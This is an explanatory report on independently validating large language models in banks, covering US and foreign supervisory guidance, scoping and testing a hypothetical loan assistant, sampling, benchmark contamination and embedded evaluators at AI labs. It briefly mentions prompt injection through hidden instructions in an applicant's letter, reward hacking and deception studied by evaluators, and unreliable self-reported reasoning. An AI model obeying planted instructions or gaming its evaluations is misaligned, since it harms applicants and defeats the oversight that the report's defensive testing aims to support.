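# Independent Review of Large Language Models: Testing Robustness, Bias and Regulatory Compliance

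## What independent validation is and how it reached language models

Independent validation is the testing and critical review of a model by people who did not build it and who have the authority to change or stop its use. The practice developed in banks for statistical models that estimate who will repay a loan, what a portfolio is worth and how much capital a bank needs to cover losses. Banks now use large language models (LLMs), programs that read and write ordinary text, for some of the same work, and validators have to decide which of their old tests are still informative.

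Other fields also require independent review. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews many kinds of medical software before sale. In the EU, insurers that use their own models to set their capital must have those models validated by people independent of the developers. But most of the general vocabulary of validation comes from bank supervisors.

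### Model risk and who checks for it

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models, including from decisions that people make based on a model's output. A credit score may rest on a poor assumption or on loan records from an economic boom. A sound score can also do damage if it was built for credit cards and someone applies it to small-business loans. The amount of risk depends partly on the model's assumptions, complexity and input quality, and partly on how much is at stake in its use. The same model can therefore pose little risk at one bank and serious risk at another, and the effort spent validating it should differ accordingly.

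The supervisors call a validator's work effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes. Validators need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and organisational standing. Standing is the easiest to neglect, but even an expert, independent validator provides no effective challenge if the lending department can ignore the findings.

Builders, validators and internal audit share the work. For a credit score, the builders choose the variables, fit the score and test it on applicants whose data they held back. The validators review those choices, rerun or extend the tests, and can refuse approval or attach limits. Internal audit checks whether the validators were rigorous and whether the bank followed its own policies, without repeating the validation. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies say the quality of a validation depends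 on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure, and they allow outside reviewers. Validation normally comes before a model's first use. When a business need is urgent, a bank may go ahead without it, and sound practice is then to limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

A validation has three parts. A review of conceptual soundness checks whether the model's design, data and assumptions suit its purpose. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what turned out to be true. For example, if a score gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 should default. If the defaults are independent of one another, chance alone will typically move that count by about seven in either direction, so a validator would report 90 defaults as a finding. Ongoing monitoring continues this kind of checking after launch, as products, customers and markets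 change.

### How an LLM produces an answer

An invented example is a loan assistant, an LLM that reads personal-loan applications, recommends to a human officer whether to approve, refer or decline each one, and gives its reason in writing.

Everything the LLM receives for one answer is its prompt. Here that means the bank's instructions, the application and whatever else the software puts in. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting known as temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If token *i* has score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

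*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*)

Suppose the loan assistant is about to name its recommendation, and "refer" has a score of 2, "approve" 1 and "decline" 0, while every other option has a negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 67% for "refer", 24% for "approve" and 9% for "decline". At 0.5, they are about 87%, 12% and under 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks "refer" practically every time. At ordinary settings, the same application can get "refer" on one run and "approve" on the next, even though nobody has changed anything.

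Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and tool use are two additions to an LLM that matter to a validator. In RAG, the system looks up documents, such as the bank's lending policy, and places passages from them in the prompt. In tool use, the model writes a request, such as for a credit-bureau record or a debt-to-income calculation, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. Systems that chain many such steps with little human involvement are called agents, or agentic AI. A wrong recommendation might come from the LLM, an outdated policy document or a failed lookup, but the loan officer sees only the recommendation. Validation therefore needs to cover the whole system: LLM, prompt, retrieved documents, tools, filters and human steps.

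### What the conventional tests take for granted

Validators' usual methods suit conventional models, which turn structured data into a number or a class. These methods rest on six assumptions that people seldom write down, because a credit-scoring model comes close enough to meeting them.

| Presupposition | Credit score | How the loan assistant can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Structured inputs | A fixed list of fields, such as income and debts | Applicants send letters and explanations, and can put the same facts in endless different wordings |
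| One numeric output | A probability of default | The answer is a recommendation plus several sentences of reasons, and one can be right while the other is wrong |
| The same output each time | Identical fields give an identical score | Random sampling can change the recommendation on a rerun |
| Known training data | The bank holds the loan records behind the score | The LLM's developer may not disclose the training text, which could even contain the validator's test questions |
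| A later outcome to compare with | The borrower repays or defaults | Repayment bears on an approval, but no later event settles whether the written reason was a good one |
| A version that changes only when its owner changes it | The bank decides when to refit the score | The LLM's provider can update or retire the model on its own schedule |

The last column uses the word "can" because a bank has some control over what it describes. The bank can turn the temperature down, confine the answer to one of three words, or contract for a fixed version where the provider offers one. Each step restores some of the conditions the tests need, but usually makes the model less useful.

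Conventional models did not always meet the conditions either, though the problem is much worse with LLMs. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises UK banks, had already warned about routine tests of machine-learning models in general. Its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for banks, points out that standard statistical checks assume independent data and a stable environment, and that these assumptions often fail. It also notes that firms test models on clean, curated data and then deploy them in noisy or hostile conditions, so the test results are too optimistic.

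It follows that "do the old tests work on LLMs?" has no single answer. It has to be settled test by test, and there are three possible verdicts:

- A test carries over if the validator can run it and read the result exactly as before. Counting how often the loan assistant recommends approval is still counting.
- A test carries over with changes if its question still makes sense but the procedure or the reading has to be different. Checking that identical applications get identical treatment now takes many runs, and the result is a rate instead of a yes or no.
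- A test does not carry over if the thing it examines is absent or out of reach. A validator can inspect the weight that a simple credit score gives to income. The loan assistant has no such weight to look up.

### How US supervision moved

US supervisors issued guidance on bank models long before LLMs existed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued examination guidance on credit scoring in 1997. The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued the main guidance, known as SR 11-7, in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). American validators worked from SR 11-7 for fifteen years.

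On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of a validation, but applies them more narrowly. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It now defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore practically every use of an LLM, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". For models still in scope, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism".

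Two qualifications in the footnotes matter as much as the exclusion. Supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also still expect a bank's own governance to determine suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. The guidance can also apply to only part of a system. If the loan assistant uses a conventional credit score as one of its tools, the guidance covers the score but not the LLM that reads it.

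In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained the exclusion of LLMs by saying that supervisors had over time stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that fast-moving technologies may need a different approach. These are reasons to write separate guidance for LLMs, and the agencies announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do little to show that LLMs need less checking, and Bowman did not use them to argue that.

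On November 4, 2026, the OCC alone issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, which introduced a framework for bank examiners. Following an executive order from that autumn, the OCC uses "super intelligence", or SI, for the technologies that the law previously covered under "artificial intelligence", together with their promise and potential. The term therefore includes ordinary customer-service chatbots, even though "superintelligence" often means machines far beyond human ability.

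The framework's list of bank uses starts with credit decisions, so it clearly covers the loan assistant. The OCC's guiding idea is that controls could tighten as the consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. Higher-consequence uses "may warrant" more independent validation, among other things. The wording on model risk management methods is just as tentative. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, some of the principles may be instructive, and banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to a system's rate of change, variable outputs and reliance on outside providers.

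The framework sets no expectations for banks. They do not have to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Still, Morrison Foerster advises clients that it indicates what examiners may consider, and a bank that has done no testing will have little evidence to offer if an examiner asks for it.

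Three top US regulators, the Federal Reserve among them, have also been asking banks about advanced AI, including whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, a group of attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to agentic AI from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

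### Whether generative systems can or should be validated

Banks already differed on whether to validate LLMs before the April change. According to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a commentary in the trade publication Risk.net, most banks quickly rolled out Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant that runs on OpenAI's models, by classing it as a productivity tool rather than a "model", so SR 11-7 did not apply. Risk.net also surveyed 13 banks for Xiao's *The do-it-all machine* (2026). According to the summary on Risk.net's *Risk Management* page, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated LLMs by default, while the others, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided according to the level of risk. The sample is small, and the article appeared four days before SR 11-7 ended, so it cannot show whether the two banks kept validating LLMs by default afterwards.

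An AI head at a large global bank, quoted anonymously by Risk.net, put the case against validating language models bluntly: "You cannot validate a foundation model." (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that one developer trains and many customers build on.) SR 11-7 called for an evaluation of conceptual soundness and for back-tests, and both are hard to carry out on a model that gives varying answers and whose inner workings the bank cannot readily explain. Many in the industry also saw validation as an obstacle when falling behind competitors seemed the greater danger. A stronger argument than either is that validation tests whether a model performs as expected for its intended use, and an assistant that staff can ask for anything has no single intended use to test against.

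Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, took the other side in the *Journal of Operational Risk* in March 2026, arguing that banks should formally class both the generative system and each application built on it as models, and validate them before deployment. Sharma concedes that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense and can never be validated as exhaustively as deterministic models. The aim is to bring risks such as hallucination (fluent but false statements) into a process where somebody has to deal with them. Sharma would also add other controls, above all human review, which has its own limits, and a library of approved prompts. The case for validation rests on testing, but Sharma did not publish the results for confidentiality reasons, so outsiders can judge only the argument.

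The two positions are closer than they sound because they are mostly about different things. The AI head is probably right that no bank can certify an LLM for everything people might ask of it. But the loan assistant has one job, three permitted recommendations and a written lending policy to check them against. A validator can write test loan applications, run them and count the errors without knowing how the LLM works inside. The AI head's objection loses most of its force for narrow uses like this, though it still has considerable force for open-ended assistants like Copilot.

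The label "productivity tool" does not settle whether banks should validate these tools, since a summary of an applicant's file can sway a loan decision just as a score can. *Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking* (2025), a conference abstract that proposes a way to validate them, makes the same point that their outputs may never touch the financial statements and still influence business decisions. Commentators on the April guidance have mostly warned banks against reading the exclusion as permission. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to face the risks, and the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* describes bankers as left to sort out the hard cases themselves. The Risk.net commentary predicts that voluntary validation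 could become a supervisory expectation, since SR 11-7 itself codified what banks were already doing. That prediction is half right so far, because the OCC has written something for generative AI but has not set that expectation.

### Supervisors outside the United States

Other countries have not followed the American exclusion. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final model risk guideline, E-23, in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. The guideline defines models to include AI and machine-learning methods, and OSFI expects independent review in proportion to risk. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) began consulting in November 2025 on AI risk guidelines that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together the authorities of the large economies, has consulted on sound practices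 for adopting AI and planned a final report for late 2026, according to Bowman (2026), in *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*.

In the UK, by contrast, the main text is the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, which sets out five principles for managing model risk. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) limits SS1/23 to firms with permission to calculate their regulatory capital with internal models, so many smaller banks fall outside it. Within those firms it covers all model types, including AI, as the PRA confirmed in its 2025 slides. According to the slides, checking a self-adjusting model every six months may not be often enough. From April 2026, the PRA also assesses stress-testing models against SS1/23, as Lagan explains in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*. How the principles apply to prompts and retrieval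 layers is still under discussion, for example in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

UK firms seem content with the principles but much less so with the methods. At three roundtables in late 2025, several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. But the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) also reports that several doubted traditional validation could continue in its current form as generative and agentic systems spread. They thought that tracing how a model's inputs lead to its outputs was no longer tenable or fully effective for complex AI. They proposed more testing, more monitoring and firmer limits on what the whole system does, with less attention to the inside of the model. Firms have an interest in criticising validation they have to pay for, though these alternatives are not obviously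 cheaper.

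## Setting the scope and getting access to the system

Before testing the loan assistant, the validator has to decide which parts of it to review. The bank bought the LLM from an outside vendor and built the rest itself. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) argues against reviewing only the LLM. The paper comes from Prometeia, an Italian consultancy, and draws on experience of validating generative AI in financial firms. A working application also splits documents into passages, searches them, assembles the prompt, processes the output, keeps logs and hands some cases to a person, and any of these steps can go wrong.

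Suppose the bank has just raised its limit on debt payments from 35% to 40% of income, but the search step still returns the old policy. An applicant at 38% now qualifies, but the LLM recommends "decline" because it correctly applies the old policy. The LLM's score on a benchmark (a published set of test questions) would not reveal this error, and buying a better LLM would not fix it.

### The scope sheet

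The validator can fix the boundary in a scope sheet, which the developers and the lending department agree to before testing starts. For the loan assistant it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Recommending approve, refer or decline on personal-loan applications up to $25,000, with a written reason, to a loan officer who makes the decision |
| Prohibited use | Deciding without an officer; sending anything to applicants; setting interest rates; mortgages and business loans; answering officers' general questions |
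| Components | The vendor's LLM; the bank's instructions; search over the lending policy; credit-bureau lookup; debt-to-income calculator; output filter; the officer's screen and the officer's decision |
| Versions | Dated release of the LLM and its temperature; prompt number; edition of the lending policy and of the search index; release number of each tool and filter |
| Worst errors | Approving a loan the applicant cannot afford; declining a qualified applicant; giving a false reason; treating one group worse than another; exposing another customer's data; obeying an instruction hidden in an applicant's letter |

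The prohibited uses need as much care as the permitted one. A credit-scoring model can do little else, but an LLM will also answer an officer's questions about a mortgage. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists this drift beyond the approved use among the heightened risks of generative models. Each prohibition needs a control, such as an input screen with no box for officers' questions, and a test that tries to get round that control, because a rule in a staff manual will not prevent the drift.

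A pass applies only to the combination of versions that the validator tested. Vendors often sell an LLM under a general name that always points to the newest release, so the scope sheet should name a dated release if the vendor offers one.

### Who bears the errors, and how deep to go

A wrong approval can leave the applicant with debt they cannot repay and the bank with a loss, and the default eventually appears in the bank's records. A wrong decline mostly hurts the applicant and leaves no default in those records, so a validator who uses past losses to guide the testing will test too little for wrong declines. A needless "refer" is the least harmful of the three mistakes because it takes up some of an officer's time, but an assistant that refers every applicant is useless.

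Bhattacharyya and colleagues would base a model's risk rating on how heavily the business relies on its output, how much damage errors do, how complex the modelling choices are, and how feasible the necessary controls are. The rating would then set the minimum depth of the review. The OCC's framework emphasizes consequences rather than sophistication. The loan assistant rates high under both approaches because it influences who gets credit.

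It is easy to underrate how much officers' reliance on the assistant affects applicants. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications a month and the assistant wrongly recommends declining 3% of them, or 30 people. If officers catch half of those mistakes, 15 people a month, or 180 a year, lose a loan they qualified for. If busy officers catch only one in ten, the figure rises to 324 a year with the same LLM. The officer's behaviour is part of the system, and a validator who tests only the recommendations will measure how often the assistant is wrong but not how many people wrongly lose a loan.

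A few dozen test cases and a check on data handling may be enough for a tool that drafts internal memos. For the loan assistant, the validator should examine every component on the sheet and test each of the worst errors separately.

### From a list of risks to a list of tests

"It might treat people unfairly" is a worry, and nobody can run a worry. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, offers a way to turn one into a test: put each possible failure into one of six risk categories, find the layer of the system most directly responsible, and attach a type of test to it. The layers are the guardrails (input checks, content filters and policy rules), the orchestration (the software that retrieves documents and builds the prompt), and the surrounding system with its screens and logs. Applied to the loan assistant, the method gives the following plan:

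| Risk category | Possible failure | Test | Main layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Applies the old 35% limit | Cases with required facts set by lending experts; a check on which passages the search returned | Orchestration |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Advises on a mortgage | Requests that the assistant must refuse | Guardrails |
| Privacy and security | Repeats another applicant's details | Fictitious identifiers planted in the documents, then attempts to extract them | Guardrails, orchestration, logs |
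| Bias and unfairness | Gives some groups vaguer reasons | Paired prompts that differ in one attribute; comparison of subgroups | Orchestration, system |
| Instability under change | Stops referring borderline cases after a vendor update | A frozen set of cases, rerun after every change | Orchestration, monitoring |
| Adversarial use and misuse | Obeys an instruction in an applicant's letter | Deliberate attacks, with the successful ones kept as permanent tests | Guardrails, orchestration |

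Software can run much of this testing without human help. Zhou rates the potential for automation as high for refusals and planted identifiers. Zhou rates it as only medium for bias, because experts have to interpret the differences, and for attacks, because people still do part of the searching. Zhou also wants decision rules that tie results to actions. For example, the bank could decide in advance to block the launch if even one identifier leaks.

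Zhou derived the categories from published research and from experience with an assistant in clinical research software, so a lender should expect gaps. Two stand out for the loan assistant. The "instability" category covers deterioration over time or after an update, but no category covers a system that gives different answers to the same application on the same day. There is also no category for an officer who stops reading and clicks "agree". The validator should add a row for each.

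### Reviewing the design and the data

Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who work at the US bank Wells Fargo but wrote in their own names, adapted the review of conceptual soundness to generative models while SR 11-7 was still in force. They divide it into six checks:

1. **Literature and choice of model.** The validator reviews what researchers know about the LLM's abilities and weaknesses, and asks why the bank chose it for this job.
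2. **Data quality.** This covers privacy, the sampling of test cases and the consistency of the labels that people gave them.
3. **Specification.** The developers have to justify the prompt, the temperature and similar settings, and any fine-tuning (further training on the bank's own examples).
4. **Explainability.** The validator looks for evidence of what drives the output.
5. **Fairness.** The validator tests whether the system disadvantages members of minority groups.
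6. **Benchmarking.** The developers compare their design with alternatives.

In design review, the validator still asks whether the design suits the purpose, but now examines a prompt and a search index instead of variables and coefficients. Benchmarking changes least, at least for the recommendation. The validator can run the bank's existing credit score and a few policy rules on the same applications, and if these do as well as the LLM, the developers need to explain why they used an LLM. Payzun and colleagues likewise want the simplest design that fits. A small model may be enough for a narrow classification task, and retrieval makes sense when answers must rest on internal documents. They also want the validator to check that the developers wrote down their assumptions about users, source data, escalation and outside suppliers.

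Data review carries over, with changes, to the data that the bank supplies, but not to the vendor's training data. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to test the integrity of data on that scale, and the bank usually does not have the vendor's data. Of the bank's own data, the lending policy in the search index now needs the scrutiny that loan records used to get, because an outdated or duplicated page can directly cause a wrong recommendation. Pattern searches can find card numbers, social security numbers and email addresses in the bank's files, but they will miss an applicant's remark that her sister works at the local branch. If the applications have no obvious segments, software can group them by similarity of meaning, and the validator can then check that the test sample draws on every group.

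Payzun and colleagues sort the evidence for a whole system into five pillars: data, model design, performance, model use and governance, and IT architecture and implementation. They treat the pillars as separate assessments, and a good result on one does not make up for a missing result on another. Evidence on data, performance and IT is mainly quantitative, while evidence on design and governance is mainly qualitative. All of it goes into a package that supports a decision to approve, conditionally approve or reject the system. As a position paper, their work offers a sensible way to organise the review but does not prove that banks using it catch more failures.

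### What the vendor does not show

A bank that buys access to an LLM normally cannot see its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, but few validators could learn much from them anyway. Unannounced changes to the model are a more practical problem because, as Zhou points out, they can make the product behave differently even when nobody has changed the customer's own code.

Vendors' documents fill some of these gaps. The validator can use them to find the release date, the data-retention terms, the known weaknesses and the results of general tests, and has little reason to redo all of that work. The documents tend to include less about training data than a lender would like. Stanford CRFM, in its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, gave OpenAI a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can opt out, but a validator cannot tell from this what the model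 learned about credit and neighbourhoods.

Some vendors also bring in outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* gives protection against self-confirmation as one reason for doing so, and also covers the confidentiality and publication terms. A validator should read such terms alongside the results. Vendor documents cannot replace a test on the bank's own applications, with its prompt and policy, because the vendor has never seen that combination.

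Outside testers may get much more access to the model than a customer such as a bank, which normally gets the ordinary interface. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), from a survey of AI companies, lists that interface, with its normal filters, as the lowest level of access. The higher levels are the same interface without safety filters, a model without its training against harmful answers, fine-tuning without safety checks, and direct access to the weights and internal activity.

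It can still learn a great deal, because it owns everything around the LLM. Payzun and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence, and the applicant at 38% shows what each one adds:

- **Black-box** evidence is the input and the final output. The validator sees "decline", compares it with the current policy and knows that it is wrong, but not why.
- **Grey-box** evidence adds part of what happened in between, such as the retrieved passages. The old policy is there, so suspicion falls on the search.
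- **White-box** evidence is the full trace of steps, including every tool call and its parameters. The search request turns out to have had no date filter. Traces also expose right answers reached in the wrong way, such as a correct approval for which the assistant never looked up the credit record.
- **Replay** evidence comes from running the case again with one component changed. The validator supplies the new policy, keeps everything else fixed and sees whether "decline" becomes "approve".

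If the assistant recommends "approve" in 24% of runs whichever policy it is given, a single replay will seem to confirm a wrong diagnosis about a quarter of the time, so the validator needs several runs with each policy.

"White-box" here means being able to see the system's steps. AI researchers often use the term for access to a model's weights, but none of these four kinds of evidence requires that access. They do require good logging. A bank that keeps only the final recommendations has made its own system a black box, and the bank is responsible for that, not the vendor. A trace may also include the LLM's own account of its reasoning, which may or may not be accurate.

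### Independence, and evaluators inside the AI companies

Independence also depends on access, along with pay, reporting line and the right to make findings known. An in-house validator is paid by the bank whose system is under review, so other safeguards have to protect the validator's independence. The validator's bonus should not depend on the launch, and the validator should report to someone outside the lending department. Decision-makers should receive the findings in the validator's own words, but the findings usually do not need to be made public.

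It matters much more for the companies that build LLMs, where the public is not represented on the committee. Outside evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow, partly because many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. This extends the argument for reviewing the whole system to the developer. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain from deeper access, but the argument is sound.

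On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six team members have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

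A developer can redact much of the evidence in a review without blocking its publication. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and indicate which findings depended on them. Readers therefore know which findings they are taking on trust, but they cannot check the reasoning for themselves.

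OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, with limits on what they can see and a right to explain those limits publicly, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail:

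- **Access:** Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw written reasoning, and with some of OpenAI's internal evaluations. It can ask for more, OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report what OpenAI refused.
- **Pay:** Transluce takes no money. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment.
- **Staff:** OpenAI approves the individuals.
- **Reporting line:** Disputes can go up to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted report.
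- **Publication:** Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Transluce itself says that this is not comparable to employee-level access. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI broke its promise but considers the assessors credible and the work valuable. Both companies gave up control over what evaluators could publish, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that they had sought significant control for fear of exposing trade secrets.

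Who should pay for the review is also unsettled. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. A firm of Accenture's size is unlikely to depend much on one contract, but it may still have a reason to please Anthropic, which decides whether to renew it.

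Taking no money does not guarantee independence either. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, citing its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Bank supervisors expect a validator to have enough standing to bring about changes, and the terms that Transluce lists include no power to hold back a model. These evaluators can inform the public and embarrass a company, but they do not yet provide independent validation in the banking sense.

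The loan assistant's validator can use their reports as background reading on the choice of LLM. The ban on publishing about internal-only models hardly affects a bank, since banks buy released ones. The subject matter is the greater limitation. Transluce is examining how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly), and that work won't show whether the assistant applies a 40% debt limit.

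## Building the test cases and scoring the answers

To find out whether the loan assistant applies the 40% debt limit, the validator needs a set of applications and the right answer to each. Payzun and colleagues recommend that the bank define correct, incomplete and unsafe answers, and decide which cases should go to a person, before choosing a metric. For the recommendation, lending experts read each application against the current policy and write down "approve", "refer" or "decline". For the written reason, they list the facts it must contain, such as the applicant's debt ratio and the limit. They should do both before they see the assistant's answers, because a fluent wrong answer can sway them.

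### Where the cases come from

Real applications are usually the best source of test cases. Even before launch, the bank has years of applications that officers decided by hand, with spelling mistakes, missing pages and rambling letters. Experts have to label these applications afresh, because some of the officers' decisions were wrong at the time and others have become wrong since. For example, a decline at 38% was right under the old 35% limit but is wrong now.

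Once a system is running, its logs can help test a replacement. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers take de-identified conversations from a recent deployment, keep the opening of each one and have the new model continue from there. An outside reviewer often has no such logs. OpenAI found that WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, was a "loose but useful" substitute even though the conversations were two to three years old. Predictions based on WildChat were least accurate where real use had changed most, especially in technical and agentic work. Loan applications are private, so an outside validator will have to get them from the lender.

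Logs contain few of the rare cases that worry a validator most. Experts can write these cases, such as an applicant at exactly 40%, a payslip that contradicts the covering letter, or a letter with a hidden instruction to the software. Writing them is slow, and experts tend to write about failures they already have in mind. OpenAI points out that tests built around known problems may therefore be a poor guide to how often those problems occur in ordinary use.

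An LLM can write thousands of further cases cheaply. The safest way is for the validator to pick an income and a set of debts, work out the right recommendation, and only then have the LLM write an application around them. Someone still has to check a sample, because the LLM may drop a debt or change a figure, which would make the answer key wrong. Synthetic applicants also tend to be tidier than real ones.

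The validator should report results separately for real, expert-written and synthetic cases. A random sample of real applications shows how often the assistant errs. Expert-written and synthetic cases show whether it makes a particular error, but a 10% failure rate on cases designed to be hard is weak evidence of the rate among ordinary applicants.

### Sampling by cluster

A random sample can miss small groups. If 3% of applicants are self-employed people with irregular income, a sample of 300 applications would include about nine of them, too few to reveal anything but severe problems.

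Conventional credit data often has a field, such as employment type, that the validator can use to draw enough cases from each group. Where free text has no such field, the validator can draw cases from the clusters of similar applications used in the data review. Bhattacharyya and colleagues form these clusters with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. After the test, they also look for clusters in which the system does badly.

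Say this produces six clusters, one of which is the 3% with irregular income, and the validator draws 50 applications from each. The assistant gets one wrong in each of the five large clusters (2%) and ten wrong in the small one (20%). The plain average over all 300 cases is 5%, which overstates the overall error rate because the small cluster makes up a sixth of the sample but only 3% of the population. Weighting each cluster by its real share gives 0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 20%, or about 2.5%. The validator needs the weighted figure for the overall error rate and the 20% for the finding about irregular income.

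A person needs to check the clusters before anyone relies on them. The algorithm may group letters by writing style or length instead of by anything that matters to a credit decision. Reading ten applications from each cluster is usually enough to tell whether this has happened.

The more cases a test includes, the lower the failure rate it can rule out when it finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *f*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A model with no failures in 300 cases could therefore still have a failure rate of about 1%, or ten applications a month at a bank that receives 1,000. This holds only if the cases are independent, and 300 rewordings of ten applications are closer to ten independent cases than to 300.

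### Why a benchmark score does not validate the system

Payzun and colleagues accept public benchmarks for comparing models and drawing up a shortlist, but these benchmarks cannot replace a bank's own test cases. They turn financial work into fixed questions with reference answers. FinanceBench, for example, tests whether a model can answer questions about company filings. It contains neither this bank's lending policy nor its search index, so even a perfect score could not rule out an error like the outdated 35% limit.

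Benchmark scores may also be too high because test questions or their answers appeared in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes: scraped copies of the benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, practice data that resembles them, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher leaderboard rank.

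*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) directly measured how much seeing a question in training raises a model's score, which cannot be determined just by finding the question in the training data. Singh wrote 2,048 families of small programming tasks with four possible answers each, and made the right answer depend on an arbitrary private fact, so a model without the fact could only guess. Singh then trained two versions of each model, gave each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their scores on the same tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from a base of about 25%. The training repeated each record 32 times, so these figures do not show how much contamination inflates a commercial model's score.

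The result on reworded tasks is more useful to a validator. Exposure still added 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks and 2.8 to 5.6 when Singh changed their structure, so rewording an old benchmark question does not remove the effect of exposure. A validator also cannot assume that contamination affects all models equally. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites a machine-translation study in which larger models were more sensitive to contamination, and *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) concludes that two similar scores can differ substantially in credibility.

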